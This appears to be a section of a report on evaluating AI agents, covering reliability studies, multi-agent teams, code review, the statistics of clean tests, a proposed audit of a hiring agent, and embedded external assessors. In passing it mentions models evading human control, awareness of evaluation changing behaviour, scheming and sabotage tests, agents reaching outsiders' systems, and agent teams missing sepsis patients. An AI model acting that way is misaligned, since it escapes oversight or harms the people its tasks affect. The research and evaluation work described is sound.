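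Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with several of these points but objecting to blanket statements. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and deciding which takes skill. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish between two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineers assess a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Researchers who work on the most advanced models also worry about dangers that do not depend on one use, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb. An employer that builds a shortlisting agent on such a model inherits those dangers and cannot remove them by training its recruiters.

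Agents have changed the dispute since 2024. If someone asks one agent to write the email, build the fake web page and collect the passwords, the agent has the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks, so training it to refuse could work. But an attacker can split the job between several models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people can combine individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that none of them could reliably do alone.

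### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more capable models make more dependable agents. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data.

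One thing they measured was whether an agent gets the same result each time. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose one agent always succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while another succeeds at every task 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. An employer could learn which 20 tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail at any task.

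Over the two years, the models' overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Consistency remained low, and many models still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Reliability did improve in some respects. Recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke far fewer customer service rules. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster, so the small overall gain excludes the measure closest to harm. The consistency formula can also penalise progress, because a model that fails a task every time scores 1 and a successor that succeeds half the time scores 0.

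The study covers two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and a language model judged whether agents had broken the rules. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but should not work unsupervised.

### Teams of agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. Srinivasan and colleagues asked a single Claude agent, and separately a team of nine with one manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis,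 so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first target. Even if it treated nobody else, it would have spent an average of $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs tended to save money but miss patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the two weakest. The models ranked differently on a second job, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing the single agent would not have predicted either result, and testing the team on one job would not have predicted the result on the other.

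Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program or to try to fix a problem they noticed outside their own part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. They tried several remedies. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. The table compares four other arrangements and the single agent with the ordinary team, on average across models.

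| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Gain after adjusting for whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 3.2 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
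| Team with both the document and the safety lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that the team did worse because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making every agent more cautious. Combining the document with a safety lead was also the most reliable remedy for the news recommender, although one model's team remained 8 points behind.

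The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. A Claude model with access to each program's results read the transcripts and recorded what the agents had done. It had to quote evidence, but the results could still have influenced what it recorded. For the news recommender, the same behaviour consistently explained the gap for only one model. The study also treats the single agent's balance between money and patients as the right one, and it covers only Anthropic's models.

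Those agents all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person when those people all need the same thing. Across 77 invented scenarios, it compared a separate agent for each person with a single agent that served everyone. Each pair of figures in the table gives Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The figures for the budget and the code queue are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving another patient stranded.

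| What the agents shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | A lead, a stated order of priority and dropping the last job (97%, 97%) |
| A clinic's calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Firmer booking instructions (95%, 92%) |
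| A group order or booking | Met a person's special request about twice as often | – | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The reasons differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they had only the shared calendar and patient notes, and 70% of the time when they could also message one another.

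In the group orders, one person might ask to eat early because of a medicine. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it, because the software delivered messages only between turns. Even a more capable model cannot act on a message it has not received. When the researchers reran orders that had failed, Opus 5 agents met the request in 46% of reruns with the system unchanged and in 73% with the block on early checkout. Putting a lead agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, although lead agents had helped with the computing budget and the sepsis program.

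A remedy from one setting may therefore fail in another, and some remedies are not always available. When agents working for strangers use the same booking system, they have no common manager, and the people they serve may not want a single agent to have everyone's information. The clinic and the orders were also simulated, with no real patients.

Agents that think alike can also waste resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents choosing among services left capacity unused even after sharing evidence of what was available. Giving each agent in a group a different number in its input reduced the waste. This problem is similar to, but milder than, the correlated errors that can leave one applicant with no employer.

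### Software output and the steps after it

Programmers have used agents long enough for researchers to follow the results through later steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The average number of *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, rose from 21 to 44 per active developer per month. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the researchers cannot attribute all of this rise to AI. Their main estimate of the increase due to AI is 46%.

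The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, but the company was handling three times as many changes, so it was undoing more of them in total. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Software reviewed most of the code instead, so there are now fewer people to catch a mistake that neither the writing agent nor the reviewing software can recognise. The study by He and colleagues had no data on service failures or harm to customers.

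*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors differently, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved changes to their code 180% more often, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps did not. The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, combine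 and release the code, and those steps have not sped up as much.

Both studies measure output rather than harm, but they show that a large gain in one component can lead to a smaller gain in the final result. The steps that delay useful software also delay faulty software, so a company that removes them to get more benefit from its agents may also release more errors.

### How many harms a clean test allows

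After *n* tests without a harm, the true rate of harm *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the same limit as for incident-free uses. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* tests, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5%. The limit matters more for agents because they can handle so many tasks.

| Tests without a harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms a day at that rate, with a million tasks a day |
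|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot distinguish a harmless agent from one that hurts 1,000 people a day. Testing alone cannot show that severe harms are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by counting failures would take three billion hours without one. Engineers therefore also have to limit the damage a failure can do, for example by withholding permissions from the agent.

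The formula assumes that test tasks resemble real ones and that failures are independent, but neither assumption is safe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. Failures may not be independent either, because a single faulty update can cause the same harm to thousands of people at once. Evaluators can avoid artificial tests by checking 3,000 randomly chosen real tasks after release, but by then the agent may already have hurt someone.

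### A proposal for evaluating a shortlisting agent

The following evaluation is a proposal that no employer has tried, and its numbers are invented. A company hires customer service staff for many offices. Its AI agent reads the applications, emails applicants about missing details and gives a recruiter ten names for each vacancy. The recruiter decides whom to interview.

The evaluation would cover the whole hiring process, from the job advertisement to six months after the new employee starts work. It would also cover people who never applied but whom the agent writes to or about, such as referees.

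A rejection counts as a harm only if it results from an error or from a reason unrelated to the work.

| Harm | Who bears it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs a suitable applicant an interview | The applicant | Two recruiters who have not seen the agent's list judge a random sample of rejected applications |
| A group gets fewer jobs for no reason related to the work | Members of that group | Selection rates at each step and for the whole chain |
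| The agent records something false or reveals something private | Applicants and referees | An auditor compares a random sample of notes and emails with the original documents |
| Many employers reject the same suitable person | The applicant | Employers that use the same agent combine their decisions |

The recruiters who judge the sample may share the prejudices of the people who made the original decisions. The company would therefore also interview a random one in 20 rejected applicants and hire the good ones. This would show whether the agent and the recruiters overlook people who turn out to do the job well.

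The company would randomly divide its vacancies into three groups. Recruiters would fill the first without an agent, the second with the current agent and the third with a version that has a more accurate model. The difference in outcomes between the last two groups would show the effect of the more accurate model. Randomising whole vacancies keeps competition between applicants from distorting the comparison.

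Suppose the current agent causes the company to reject 20% of suitable applicants by mistake, and the company wants to detect a fall to 15%. By the usual formula for trials, each group needs about 900 suitable applicants. If each vacancy has ten suitable applicants, and 5% of the variation in their results comes from differences between vacancies, each group needs about 1,300 applicants, or 130 vacancies. A large employer could manage this within a year, but a small one would have to join with other customers of the same vendor.

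Evaluators would plant errors to find out whether recruiters catch the agent's mistakes. They would occasionally add an invented applicant who clearly lacks a required licence to a shortlist, or put a clearly suitable one among the rejections. They would correct the list before any decision took effect, so no real applicant would lose a place. If recruiters missed 80 of 200 planted errors, the true share they miss would probably be between 33% and 47%.

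The planted errors should be rare, since recruiters who meet one every day will look harder than usual. Evaluators also have to count how often recruiters reject good recommendations, because a recruiter who rejected every list would catch all the planted unsuitable applicants. They should repeat the test after the company announces a better model, when recruiters may check less carefully.

The company also has to test the agent alongside other agents. It would have five recruiters' agents fill jobs at the same time, using one shared interview calendar, and check whether any applicant loses a slot and isn't given another. If several agents split the screening, one of them should be responsible for how the whole team treats applicants, and the evaluators should test whether that helps. Finally, they would submit the same invented applicants to several employers' agents and count the suitable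 applicants whom every agent rejects.

Every report would give totals as well as rates, because growth in use can cancel a fall in the error rate. For example, quick replies might attract more applications, raising the number of suitable applicants from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. Even if the share of suitable applicants mistakenly rejected fell from 20% to 15%, the number rejected by mistake would rise from 400 to 450.

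Any change to the model, instructions, permissions or threshold would trigger a new round of evaluation. Evaluators would first run the old and new versions on the same stored applications, then follow the applicants whom the two versions judged differently. They would measure all the harms again, not only the one the company had tried to fix. Meta's system made the audiences of housing advertisements more balanced, but it also reduced the number of people who saw them. The company would permanently handle 5% of vacancies without the agent, so that evaluators could still compare results with and without it after everyone had come to depend on it.

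Before starting, the company would write down the conditions for switching the agent off and give the power to do so to someone whose pay does not depend on the agent's success. The conditions could be that mistaken rejections are clearly more common than in the group without an agent, that recruiters miss more than half the planted errors two months in a row, or that the agent sends private information to the wrong person even once. After a shutdown, recruiters would take over the open vacancies and reconsider the people the faulty version had rejected.

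Such rules should account for chance variation. If the company compared error rates every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, and the months were independent, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring stronger evidence each month would reduce that risk, but the company would take longer to detect a real problem.

### What developers and outside assessors examine now

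Current evaluations mostly examine the model and the company that makes it. When developers release a new model, they publish a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Outside teams run some of those tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the subjects they examined for GPT-5, including deception, hacking, planning laboratory work and the ability to work alone for long periods. For the GPT-5.6 system card in July 2026, Apollo Research tested for deception, sabotage and *scheming*, the secret pursuit of a goal.

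The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests leading models for dangerous abilities. It publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests, which Paliskara and colleagues used for their simulated teams. These tests matter because a model's dangerous abilities are present wherever it is used, and an employer has neither the skill nor the access to test for them.

But even for those dangers, testing the finished model may come too late. In 2026, some agents working on test tasks reached real systems belonging to outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught such incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, as on the model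 itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had already taken this view in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whole companies rather than single models.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees, who work in its offices, what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

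Anthropic used its power to remove findings from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It took out most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it was allowed to disclose the removal and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers can therefore see how large the gap is, but they cannot check the conclusions for themselves.

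In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

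OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same complaint but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily.

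These assessors' work is closer to the proposal above because they can examine parts of the system that a test of the model leaves out, such as monitoring and the company's internal use of its agents. But they assess whether a developer can keep its models under control, not whether an employer's agent turns away suitable people. Evaluating the shortlisting agent would still require the employer's records and a comparison group.

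After release, a company that hosts a model can monitor requests and suspend people who misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than making the model safe, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than a single request. In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well such monitoring works. The software studies used other post-release records, which showed who had adopted which tool and how much they produced.

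All of these records are about the people who use an agent. A job applicant whom the agent rejects is not a user and may not know it exists. The developer's logs may show that the agent recommended a rejection, but not whether the applicant could have done the job. The employer could find that out, but it cannot see whether the same agent also rejected her at other companies. Outside researchers usually have neither the developer's records nor the employer's, and they do not know how many tasks an agent handles, which permissions its customers have given it or how many complaints they have received.
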